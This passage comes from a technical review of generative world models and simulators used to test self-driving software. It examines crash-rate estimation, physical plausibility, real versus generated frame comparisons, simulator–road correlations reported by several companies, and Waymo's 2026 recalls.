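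| Stage | Frames | Neutral world model correct | Vista correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 30 | 90% | 100% |
| During the crossing | 30 | 100% | 30% |

The neutral model's three errors were all premature braking, in the last frame before the dummy started to move. Vista's errors were worse because it selected driving on towards the dummy. In one example, Vista kept the dummy at a constant distance even though the van should have been approaching it, and scored driving on at 0.75 and braking at 0.59. For the same frame, the neutral model scored driving on at 0.06 and braking at 0.98.

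This experiment answers part of the objection about the recorded path. The path for driving on during the crossing was hypothetical, so it couldn't reveal a crash, yet the neutral model still showed the danger. But the test is small, because the 30 frames in each stage come from only six crossings and neighbouring frames look much alike. The team also didn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as braking whenever a detector finds a person in the van's path, which might have done equally well. The neutral model never controlled the van, and it needs about 23 seconds to generate a four-second clip.

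### Why counting generated crashes does not give a crash rate

A collision recall of 86 per cent may sound high enough to estimate how often a policy would crash. An illustration with an invented crash frequency shows why it isn't. Suppose a tester simulates 10,000 situations, and 10 of them should end in a crash. With the recall and false collision rate measured on MM-AU, the simulator would show:

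true crashes: 0.86 × 10 ≈ 9

false crashes: 0.08 × 9,990 ≈ 800

Only about one in 90 generated crashes would be real. Safe situations are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate in the safe ones produces more false crashes than the policy causes real ones.

| False collision rate | True crashes shown | False crashes shown | Share that are true | Apparent crash rate | Correct crash rate |
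|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9 | 800 | 1% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

At a false collision rate of 1 per cent, the simulator becomes useful for finding possible faults, because a person could watch all 109 crash clips and look for the real ones. But the apparent crash rate is still about 11 times too high. For half of the generated crashes to be real, the false collision rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent. To show that a model meets that rate, a tester would need about 3,500 safe clips with no false crashes, and the Wisconsin team used 150 safe clips.

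In principle, a tester could correct for the errors with a standard formula:

correct rate = (apparent rate − false collision rate) / (recall − false collision rate)

With the exact numbers in the example, the formula gives the correct answer, 0.1 per cent. If the tester took the false collision rate to be 7.9 per cent instead of 8, the formula would give 0.23 per cent, more than twice the correct value. Measuring the false collision rate on 50 clips leaves a range of about 16 percentage points.

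More safe clips would narrow that range, but the error rates also depend on what is being simulated. The 86 per cent recall was measured half a second before impact, with a path recorded in a real crash, and the 8 per cent comes from calm driving. A new policy will encounter a different mix of situations, with different error rates. A policy that drives closer to other cars may cause more false crashes as well as more real ones, so even comparing it with a more cautious policy would be unreliable.

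A longer drive is more likely to contain a false crash. Each clip lasts about four seconds, so a 20-second drive needs five clips. If every clip had an independent 8 per cent chance of a false crash, about a third of safe 20-second drives would contain at least one. At 1 per cent, about one in 20 would.

The neutral model also wasn't designed to reproduce real frequencies. Crash clips made up 41 per cent of its training examples, a far higher share than on any road. Its settings also exaggerate what it learned. At each denoising step, the program compares the neutral model's prediction with the original video generator's and multiplies the difference by a factor that rises from 1 at the start of the clip to 9 at the end. Changing this factor could change both the recall and the false collision rate, but the team didn't report testing this.

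### When the generated crash breaks the laws of physics

Even when a model shows a crash, the vehicles may not behave as they would in a real one. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) lists collisions that leave the cars undamaged as a common fault of driving world models.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, measured such faults with general video models. They gave each model the start of a crash between two vehicles, reconstructed the movement of both from the generated video, and checked it against the laws of mechanics. The total momentum, mass times velocity, should stay nearly the same during the short moment of impact, because the forces between the vehicles are far greater than any others. The benchmark's error is the change in total momentum relative to the momentum the vehicles brought in:

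momentum error = |total after − total before| / Σ (mass × speed before)

A second measure checks that the vehicles don't gain kinetic energy, since a collision can only use it up.

| Video | Momentum error | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference crashes | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 14 billion parameters | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Google Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, 2 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.86 |
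| The same model after training on crashes | 0.65 | 0.55 |

In one clip from Veo, two vehicles nearly stopped on impact and then sped up again. In a clip from the smaller Cosmos model, a van passed through another vehicle. Training on crashes fixed that example and brought the measures of stable appearance most of the way to the reference values, but it closed only about half of the gap in energy and a little over 40 per cent of the gap in momentum. These tests didn't cover OmniDreams, which NVIDIA built from a model in the same family as Cosmos-Predict2.

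The benchmark gives a clip an error of 1 on both measures if the vehicles never meet, so a high average could mean that the crashes were physically wrong or that many of them never happened. The second problem would be closer to survivorship bias. The test for contact is also loose. Its formula counts two ordinary cars as touching when their centres are about 6 metres apart, so cars passing in neighbouring lanes could qualify. The reference crashes also appear to gain energy, so part of every score must be measurement error.

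For a pass-or-fail test, whether there is an impact matters more than the physics after it. That physics becomes more important if the tester wants to know how severe the crash was, or whether the impact pushed the car into the path of another vehicle.

### Simulated accidents and prescribed ones

Real accident videos are scarce, and the vehicles' paths have to be estimated from the images. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA simulator instead, as Xiaomi later did. It combined about 4 million clips of real driving with 88,000 clips from CARLA, roughly half of them dangerous. In the dangerous clips, a competent program drove for one second, then another program took over for four seconds and turned without reason, forced its way into another lane, or switched off the brakes and accelerated into the car ahead.

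Adding the CARLA clips improved ReSim's path-following even in ordinary driving. On Waymo recordings that were not used to train ReSim, the path recovered from the video was 0.86 metres from the commanded one with the clips and 1.18 metres without them. Vista's error was 1.89 metres, and the measurement had an error of 0.58 metres. For dangerous actions, the evidence is a survey in which people compared videos from several models and preferred ReSim's for both realism and path-following.

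Yang and colleagues also trained a second network on CARLA to score the generated videos, with penalties for failures such as collisions. On 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed, choosing paths by these scores gave an average of 74.1 out of 100. Leaving the CARLA clips out of the world model's training lowered this to 69.7, so the simulated accidents helped by only 4.4 points. Vista's own scoring method gave 59.2, and averaging the two proposed paths gave 66.8. The study didn't measure collision recall, which is how often ReSim generates a crash when one would happen.

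Another approach searches for dangerous futures that a diffusion model can already generate but that ordinary random draws of its starting noise may miss because they are rare. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the noise step by step until the video shows a chosen event. The program gives a model that processes video and text a yes-or-no question, such as whether a collision occurs, and changes the noise to make "yes" more likely. It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise produces implausible videos. In tests with driving and robot-arm models, this raised the share of serious outcomes found from 54 to 94 per cent.

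The search is limited by what the model has learned is plausible. If a model has learned that vans always stop, there may be no ordinary noise that makes the van keep going. Because the program deliberately looks for the worst outcome, the number of crashes it finds doesn't measure how likely they are.

A tester can also prescribe the dangerous movement. In 158 nuScenes scenes, the Wisconsin team gave the neutral model a set of boxes that steered another road user into conflict with the ego vehicle. In the resulting videos, vehicles moved sideways by about 96 per cent of the prescribed distance and pedestrians by about 84 per cent. So if the boxes moved a pedestrian one metre further into the lane, the pedestrian in the video would move about 84 centimetres, which could turn a collision into a near miss.

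Jing, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CrashDojo*, avoid the video problem by working only with the positions of vehicles. Their program uses statistics on how real accidents begin to choose which car will cause trouble and how, for example by braking ahead of the ego vehicle or cutting in from the next lane. It fixes the manoeuvre and its timing before the drive starts. For a cut-in, the car's sideways position follows a smooth curve:

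position = start + distance × (10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵)

Here u rises from 0 to 1 during the lane change. Every half second, the program recalculates the other car's path in response to the ego vehicle's actions, but it keeps to the original manoeuvre. If the policy brakes early, the other car still cuts in, so the test stays the same for every policy. Contact is determined by geometry, so there is no doubt about whether a crash took place.

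Jing and colleagues ran five driving policies through 200 recorded scenes. In three of four groups of tests, CrashDojo produced at least as many collisions with the chosen car as SAFE-SIM, an earlier method. In all four groups, the chosen car hit bystanders less often and left the road less often than it did with SAFE-SIM.

The method has gaps as a test of real driving. It limits the other car's braking to 6 metres per second squared, although a car on a dry road can brake at nearly 8, so it leaves out the hardest emergency stops. The program is also designed to cause collisions, some of which may be impossible for any driver to avoid. Testing a policy that receives camera images would still require a generative model to draw the scene, and that model would have to keep the other car visible and in the right place until impact.

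## Does driving software react to generated frames as it does to real ones?

An error in a generated frame can change what driving software does even if people wouldn't notice it. For example, if a simulator makes a parked car five per cent too small, a policy that estimates distance partly by size could place the car too far away and brake later. Other errors, such as garbled lettering on a shop sign, are obvious to people but probably wouldn't change the path a policy plans.

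Even real images can make driving software fail when the camera setup differs from the one it was trained on. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, ran a published vehicle detector on images from a test car with five cameras. The cameras were mounted 20 to 30 centimetres higher than those used in training, had a wider field of view, and recorded ten frames a second instead of two. The detector scored 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a person could easily find the cars in the same images. Correcting for the three differences, without retraining the detector, raised the score to 0.420, and more than half of the gain came from correcting the timing. A simulator that gets the lens or frame rate slightly wrong could cause similar failures, and a tester might blame the driving policy for them.

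Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that how realistic a simulator has to be depends on its purpose. One that is good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A policy that goes straight from camera images to a path both perceives and plans, so it needs a simulator realistic enough to test perception.

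### Same moment, two images

The most direct check is a paired test. A tester takes a real frame, generates the view from the same place at the same moment, gives both to the same policy, and compares the plans:

plan difference = |endpoint planned from the real frame − endpoint planned from the generated frame|

The policy's other inputs, such as the car's speed, stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues at Toyota and the University of North Texas ran this test on OmniDreams with SimWAM, a policy that uses only the front camera. Their real frames came from a 13-kilometre drive through a city centre. SimWAM's four-second plans for the real and generated frames ended a median of 0.15 metres apart, and its decision to go or stop was the same on 99.0 per cent of frames. A car at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 33 metres in four seconds, so the median difference is less than half a per cent of that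 distance.

This is strong evidence that OmniDreams can stand in for a real camera under these conditions, but the median doesn't reflect the worst cases. A policy that swerved on one generated frame in a hundred could have the same median as one that never swerved.

The 1 per cent of frames with a different decision also matters more than it seems, because the policy plans seven or eight times in each four-second event of the team's closed-loop tests. If the disagreements fell at random, about 7 per cent of events would contain at least one, while the success rates of the team's two best training methods, 95.2 and 93.0 per cent, differ by only 2.2 points. The disagreements probably cluster in a few difficult moments. They would then affect fewer events, but those moments are likely to decide whether the policy passes.

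A policy can also score well on a paired test while making little use of its camera, because both plans start from the same speed and recent motion, and the policy may base much of its plan on those numbers. A policy that ignored its camera completely would score perfectly. When Zhu and colleagues trained SimWAM on their own recordings, it learned to slow down when the acceleration reading showed that the human driver had begun to brake, regardless of what was on the road. They countered this by hiding the acceleration in half of the training examples. A useful control would be to give the policy a real frame from a different street and see how much the plan changes, but the paper doesn't report one.

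In a second check, the team moved the simulated car along the human driver's recorded path, and it completed all 90 events. This shows that the map, the recorded traffic and the scoring rules don't turn a safe drive into a failure. The check reveals little about the images, because the car followed the same path whatever they showed. The result was also partly guaranteed, because when preparing the data, the team treated any apparent violation by the human driver as a sign of an error in the map or the recorded positions, and corrected it.

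Researchers had already run similar tests on reconstruction-based simulators. *RealEngine* (2025) tested policies that had trained only on real data, first with real sensor data and then with simulated data for the same scenes:

gap = |real score − simulated score| / the larger of the two

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three policies' plans were from the human driver's path. The error differed by about 1 per cent between real and reconstructed frames.

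Comparing a policy's plans on real and generated frames is more informative than comparing its scores. A plan that ends half a metre to the left of the human's path has the same error as one that ends half a metre to the right, so the plan could change without changing the score. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the two plans directly.

A network can produce the same output for a real image and a synthetic one for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) pairs real street images with images from a virtual copy of the same drive, in which the camera follows the real one frame by frame. It gives both to three networks, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. It then compares the outputs and the parts of each image that determined them. If a network finds the lane by its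 paint in the real image but by the edge of a shadow in the synthetic one, its outputs may match on this street but differ on another.

### Where no real frame exists

A paired test needs a real frame from the same place and time, and no such frame exists once the policy steers away from the recorded path. The same is true if the policy stays on the path but brakes earlier than the human driver did, because the other cars will have moved by the time it reaches the same spot.

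The paired test leaves out the most important frames, those just before a failure. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the human driver succeeded in all 90 events, so a policy could fail only by being somewhere the human was not at that moment. The original version of SimWAM failed in 16 of them. The last frames before each failure had no real counterpart, so the paired test can't show whether SimWAM would have reacted the same way to a real view.

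The team limited the problem by keeping events short. They write that the generated frames stay undistorted over four seconds, and that the view changes little over a few seconds because the car stays close to its recorded position. That may well be true, but the 0.15-metre result then describes OmniDreams at its best. In NVIDIA's 20-second drives, FVD nearly tripled between the first five seconds and the last five.

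Li and colleagues partly worked around the missing real frames when they tested AETHER, their reconstruction-based simulator. On the recorded path, they compared plans made from real and rendered images. Three metres to the side, they ran the policies' own object detectors on the rendered images and checked the results against the recorded positions of the other vehicles, which are known even where there was no camera. On real images, one detector scored only 0.380 and another 0.202, so a low score on simulated images means little without the score on real ones for comparison.

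### What detectors find in generated video

NVIDIA's checks of OmniDreams with a vehicle detector and a lane detector are also hard to interpret without scores on real video. The vehicle score rises as the detector finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms. The lane score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of detected lines that are correct and recall is the share of correct lines that it detects.

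*NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports detector scores of 0.400 for vehicles and 0.828 for lanes on generated video. Only an earlier NVIDIA paper, *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), also gives scores for real video. It used the same two detectors on 1,000 real clips and on generated versions of them.

| Video | Vehicle detection | Lane F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.476 | 0.637 |
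| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.394 | 0.637 |
| Cosmos-Transfer1, an older generator | 0.243 | 0.604 |

The vehicle detector reached 83 per cent of its real-video score on video from Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a model from the same family as OmniDreams. The lane detector did equally well on real and generated video. The main vehicle score tolerates errors in estimated distance, which matter a great deal for braking. On a version of the score that penalises those errors, the vehicle detector reached 80 per cent of its real-video score.

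The earlier paper's ceiling of 0.476 can't be used for OmniDreams, so the OmniDreams score of 0.400 shouldn't be read as 84 per cent of the real score. OmniDreams's lane score of 0.828 is far above the 0.637 for real video in the earlier paper, so the two sets of clips can't be equally difficult. The earlier paper also used seven cameras, while the OmniDreams scores are for the single-camera model. To find the true ceiling, NVIDIA would have to run the detectors on the real versions of its own test clips.

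A detector might score above even that ceiling on generated frames. If the labels mark a car where there was none, and the same labels steer the generator, the generator will add one. The detector then gets credit for finding a car that was not in the real scene. Generated cars may also be easier to detect than real ones because they look more typical.

Despite these problems, detector scores are useful for comparing versions of one simulator on the same clips. They tell a different story from FVD.

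| Version of OmniDreams | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle detection | Lane F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way model | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
| Causal model, many steps | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Final model, two steps | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| Final model, fast decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

The fast decoder made FVD much worse but hardly changed what the detectors found. Switching from the two-way model to the causal one worsened FVD by only 18 per cent but cut vehicle detection by 42 per cent. The decoder probably changes fine texture across the image and leaves the cars recognisable, whereas the causal model puts some cars in the wrong place or gives them the wrong shape. A developer who went by FVD would reject the fast decoder and keep the causal model, although the detector scores favour the opposite choice.

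NVIDIA's newest driving simulator has a similar mismatch. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a fast model that generates up to 11 camera views along with lidar. On seven-camera drives generated without a real starting image, the fast model had a slightly better FVD than the slow model it learned from (480 compared with 488), but its measured error in consistency between neighbouring camera views was 29 per cent higher. A policy that combines several cameras could therefore receive two different positions for the same car. NVIDIA writes that separate closed-loop validation is still needed to establish whether the model is useful for testing policies.

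Detector scores are also limited as evidence about driving because they average over many objects, so a missed car parked across the street can count as much as one straight ahead. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that a score for how accurately a policy maps its surroundings likewise doesn't directly reflect the errors that matter for planning, so its tests scored both the policy's map and its plans, on real and on rendered views.

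### OmniDreams against NuRec

A closed-loop comparison can show whether small differences in the images add up to different driving. NVIDIA tested four policies with OmniDreams and with the reconstruction-based NuRec, changing only the source of the camera images. The test covered 501 scenes of 20 seconds each.

The policies ranked in the same order in OmniDreams and NuRec. The policy NVIDIA had built from OmniDreams had the fewest collisions and departures from the road, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with four cameras, then two, then one. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams can reliably stand in for the real world when comparing policies. It argues that NuRec closely matches the real recording near the recorded path, so a simulator that agrees with NuRec there should also agree with reality.

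Four policies can rank in 24 orders, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck, but three of them are the same model with progressively fewer cameras, and almost any usable simulator would rank those three by number of cameras. Only the fourth policy's position was hard to predict. That policy also came first with NuRec's images, so its position wasn't due to being tested on images from a closely related network.

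NuRec and OmniDreams can also agree on the ranking but differ widely on individual scenes. A policy could crash in 20 scenes with NuRec and in 20 other scenes with OmniDreams, and the totals would match. For a developer who wants to find and fix faults, whether the crashes happen in the same scenes matters more than whether the totals match.

Because only the images changed, a difference in the results would have shown that at least one source of images was misleading the policies. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the two simulators can share a mistake. If the simulated traffic fails to brake behind the ego vehicle, the same rear-end collisions can happen with either source of images and make the totals more similar. Rear collisions were the most common kind in NVIDIA's other closed-loop test, so this could explain part of the agreement. *Apollo World* (2026), the technical paper on Baidu's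 simulator, acknowledges that a reliable way to separate a policy's errors from unrealistic behaviour by simulated road users still has to be developed.

NuRec also reproduces reality imperfectly. NVIDIA counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, to limit the comparison to areas where the reconstruction is good. In the AETHER experiments, however, object detection became noticeably worse from 2 metres off the path for one policy and 3 metres for another. Those experiments used a different reconstruction method, but they suggest that a 4-metre limit may be too wide.

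The limit also excludes the drives for which a generative simulator should be most useful, such as one where the policy strays 5 metres from the recorded path and hits a wall.

NVIDIA saved the paths that the policies had driven, replayed each one in both simulators, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the recorded path. Near that path, NuRec and OmniDreams had similar FVD. Further away, NuRec's FVD rose sharply while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable. This is good evidence that OmniDreams keeps producing realistic video where reconstruction fails. But FVD compares the videos with real driving in general, so it can't show whether OmniDreams correctly filled in places that no camera recorded. If a lorry hid a side street in the recording, OmniDreams may generate a convincing wall there.

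### The same street with a real car

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) included the real road in their comparison. They simulated a 450-metre residential street in Munich and had the same steering software drive it in a real Volkswagen, in CARLA with the engine's own graphics, and in CARLA with images from a Gaussian-splatting reconstruction. The software steered from the front camera while a separate controller held the speed at 20 kilometres per hour. *Cam2Sim* tests reconstructed images rather than generated ones, but the method would work for either.

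| Measure | Real car | Reconstructed images | CARLA graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Time outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67% | Not reported |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | Not reported |

With CARLA's graphics, the car left the road twice and crashed once, always in the first quarter of the route. A tester would have concluded that the software couldn't drive this street, although it had driven it three times. The map and the parked cars were the same in both simulations, so the images caused the failures.

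The reconstructed images led to the right verdict even though they were imperfect. They scored 16.7 decibels on a standard measure of how closely each image matches the real one, compared with 11.2 for CARLA's graphics, but many people would still notice a difference at 16.7.

But the car didn't drive as it had on the real street. It spent two-thirds of the drive outside the corridor that the real car had kept to, and while outside, it was off by an average of half a metre. On a street where parked cars narrow the lane, half a metre can be enough to scrape a mirror. Its steering was also about a quarter smoother than the real car's, so a test of passenger comfort would have rated the software too highly.

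The experiment is also too small to show that the simulator's pass or fail results are correct in general. Three runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 60 per cent. The real car never failed either, so the experiment couldn't test whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure.

It also does not show why the paths differed. The steering software may have reacted differently to the reconstructed images, or CARLA's car may respond to the steering wheel differently from the Volkswagen. Researchers could help separate these two explanations by giving the software real and reconstructed frames from the same positions and comparing the steering angles. Jannussi and colleagues have published the recording, the steering software and their code, so others could run this test.

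## Do results in simulation predict results on the road?

A developer has to run the same software in a simulator and on the road, then compare the results, to find out whether the simulator predicts real driving. NVIDIA's comparison of OmniDreams with NuRec can't show this because both are simulators. The Cam2Sim experiment in Munich included a real car, but it tested only one piece of steering software on one street.

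### Ranking versions, finding failures and measuring rates

A company that reports good agreement between its simulator and the road may mean that the simulator ranks software versions correctly, so the version with the fewest faults in simulation also has the fewest on the road. It may instead mean that the simulator finds the same failures that happen on the road, or that it gives the right failure rate, such as two late-braking events per 1,000 kilometres.

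| Claim | What a developer could do with it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks versions correctly | Choose which version to try on the road | Several versions driven in both places |
| Finds the road's failures | Fix faults before release | The same situations, compared case by case |
| Gives the right failure rate | Estimate how safe the vehicle is | Events per kilometre in both places |

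A simulator can rank versions of driving software correctly and still get every failure rate wrong. Suppose three versions brake late 1, 2 and 4 times per 1,000 kilometres on the road, and 10, 20 and 40 times in simulation. The simulated and real rates are perfectly correlated, but the simulated rates are ten times too high. The simulated failures may also differ in kind from the real ones. For example, the worst version might brake late for cyclists on the road but for crossing cars in simulation, so fixing the simulated fault would not make cyclists any safer.

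A simulator can produce the right failure rate but the wrong failures, just as the totals for OmniDreams and NuRec can match even if their failures differ.

Rates are especially hard to get right because they depend on how often each kind of situation occurs:

failure rate per km = Σ (situations of each kind per km) × (share of them in which the policy fails)

A simulator can estimate the share of situations that end in failure, but the number of those situations per kilometre has to come from real driving. Ranking versions of a driving system depends less on that number. If a test contains too many cut-ins, every version faces the same excess, so the order may still be right.

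### Xiaomi's six versions

In November 2026, Xiaomi published a comparison of six versions of its driving software, each tested in real cars and in closed loop with the company's world model. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that the ranking in simulation matched the ranking on the road, and gives correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking.

A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship, so Xiaomi's values are strong. They are negative probably because a higher number is better on one measure and worse on the other. For example, the simulator might give a safety score while the road test counts dangerous events. If both tests counted dangerous events, a negative correlation would mean that versions with more events in simulation tended to have fewer on the road, which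 would contradict the matching rankings.

Xiaomi describes the comparison in one paragraph that doesn't explain the sign. It also doesn't define a hazardous lane change or late braking, or give the number of events, the distance driven or the results for each version. Xiaomi presents the two faults as examples, so it may have measured others that agreed better or worse.

Six versions are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a number z whose random error is easier to describe:

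z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

95% margin on z = 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of versions. Ignoring the sign, the correlation for lane changes is 0.88, which gives a z of 1.38. With six versions, the margin is 1.13, so z could lie between about 0.24 and 2.51. Converted back, those limits are correlations of 0.24 and 0.99. The table also shows the ranges that the same correlations would give if Xiaomi had tested 18 versions.

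| Fault | Strength of correlation | 95% interval, 6 versions | 95% interval, 18 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous lane change | 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Late braking | 0.84 | 0.09 to 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.94 |

Both intervals for six versions exclude zero, so the relationship is probably real, but it could be almost perfect or too weak to be useful. If the correlation is 0.88, knowing a new version's simulated result would roughly halve the typical error in predicting its road result, but if it is 0.24, the error would fall by only about 3 per cent. The strength of the correlation also determines how much road testing a simulator can save.

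Even these intervals may be too narrow. Fisher's method assumes that the versions are independent, but successive versions of one company's software share most of their code and training data. Agreement between the two correlations adds little evidence, because both come from the same six versions, and a version that brakes late may well change lanes badly too.

One bad version can also produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose five versions have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 events in simulation, and 4, 1, 3, 5 and 2 on the road. The correlation is zero. Adding a sixth version with 12 events in both places raises the correlation to 0.87. Simulation can then be used to identify the version that is by far the worst, but not to choose among the other five.

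Xiaomi's matching rankings count against this explanation. If all six versions ranked in the same order in both tests, the probability of that by chance would be 1 in 720. This is better evidence of a relationship than the correlations. But the order may have been easy to predict, for instance if each version was a large improvement on the last. Developers often choose between two versions that differ only slightly, and without the individual results, nobody outside Xiaomi can tell how close the six were.

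On the other hand, the simulator may be better than the correlations suggest. Rare events vary by chance, so a version that brakes late nine times in one road test might easily do so six or twelve times in the next. This noise weakens the measured correlation even if the simulator is perfect. Ignoring noise in the simulated results, the standard correction is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation between road results that is real)

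If 80 per cent of the variation between the versions' road results reflected real differences and the rest was chance, a measured correlation of 0.88 would correspond to a true one of about 0.98. Interpreting Xiaomi's result therefore requires knowing the number of events.

Xiaomi concludes that its simulator is "highly reproducible" and suitable for evaluating driving software. The comparison tentatively supports using the simulator to rank software versions. It doesn't establish reproducibility, which Xiaomi could show by testing one version several times and getting similar results. The correlations also don't show that the events happened in the same situations or at the same rate.

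Late braking and bad lane changes are useful to compare because they are much more common than crashes, so a test team can count them in a reasonable time. But a version of the driving software can brake late less often and still crash more, for example if it sometimes fails to brake at all.

### Claims from other developers

XPeng has tested whether its simulator reproduces a driving policy's known mistakes. Its engineers start the simulation at a point in a recording shortly before the mistake, so the policy has time to see the scene and respond. Reviewers then judge how closely the simulated drive repeats the original mistake.

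*X-World 1.6* reports these judgments only relative to the simulator's previous version, 1.0. Version 1.6 reproduced the failure better in 19 per cent of cases, about equally well in 77.4 per cent, and worse in 3.6 per cent. The paper combines the first two groups into a figure of 96.4 per cent, but warns that this isn't a success rate. The 77.4 per cent could include cases in which neither version reproduced the failure, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the simulator reproduces most of XPeng's known failures or only a minority.

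An internal score in the same paper rises from 100 to about 125, but it adds up improvements without subtracting declines. A simulator that improved on one group of tests and declined equally on another would still score above 100.

XPeng also ran a paired test like the one Zhu and colleagues ran on OmniDreams. The average distance between the endpoints planned from real and generated video was 20.9 per cent smaller with version 1.6 than with version 1.0. The paper doesn't give the distances, so the reduction could be from about 5 metres to 4 or from about 50 centimetres to 40. The share of cases with endpoints less than 2 metres apart rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the paper doesn't give the starting share.

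The evidence from real roads is even weaker. *X-World 1.6* reports that XPeng's road testers noticed better driving after the company trained a policy in the simulator, but it does not give the measurements. Those measurements would be evidence that the simulator is useful for training, but not that its test results predict performance on the road.

Reproducing a known failure is also easier than finding a new one, because the engineers already know where to start the simulation and what to look for. To measure how well a simulator finds unknown failures, a company could test a version of its driving software in simulation and record the failures before driving it on the road. It could then calculate the share of road failures that the simulator had predicted. Checking whether the simulator predicts failures that wouldn't happen is harder, because the company would have to stage the dangerous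 situations, probably on a test track.

Wayve says early studies of GAIA-3 show that simulated results closely match those from real driving. It also says the model cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth. James, who reported both claims in December 2025, does not give a correlation, the number of software versions or a definition of a rejected test.

If "rejected" means that engineers threw a test away because the generated video was unusable, a lower rejection rate makes testing more efficient but doesn't show that the remaining tests give the right result. A fivefold cut in the rejection rate could also mean a fall from 50 per cent to 10 or from 5 per cent to 1. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a project to establish whether models like GAIA-3 can be used in safety evaluation.

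When Waymo announced its world model in February 2026, it wrote that its driving software masters complex situations in simulation long before encountering them on public roads. The announcement gives no correlation between simulated and real results. Some of Waymo's failures on the road are public, however, because US law requires companies to report safety defects to the regulator.

### The flooded road

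On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo restricted service in areas at risk of flooding that same day and decided on a recall four days later.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In its report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This is normal for a software fault, since every car runs similar software and is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation.

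Waymo's immediate remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood, but didn't make the cars stop for floodwater. The company was still working on a permanent solution, and NHTSA replied that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

Two months before this incident, Waymo had published a simulated drive through a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the water. The car on the real road recognised the hazard but made the wrong decision about how to respond, so the incident does not by itself show that the simulation failed.

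Testing that decision requires both a realistic picture of a flood and a rule that counts driving into deep water as a failure. If the rules cover only collisions and leaving the road, a car that slows down and drives through the generated water will pass. The simulator could instead calculate whether the car loses control, but that requires the water's depth, which a generated image doesn't specify. Waymo's file doesn't mention simulation, and the field for the cause of the defect is blank.

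### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, involved construction sites on freeways. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

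NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo's update addressed both faults and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. The recall file doesn't describe how Waymo tested the update.

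Cars continued to enter closed lanes. Waymo reported eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of them caused a collision or an injury.

Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States and issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles. By the end of November it still had no permanent fix.

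These figures don't show whether the June update helped. The June file lists 13 incidents from April and May, and Rivers reports 11 from October and November, but neither gives the distance driven on freeways. If Waymo's cars drove three times as far in the autumn, the rate could have fallen a lot. The 13 earlier incidents also happened on only three dates, so they aren't independent. When a closure confuses the software, several cars can make the same mistake there before anyone intervenes.

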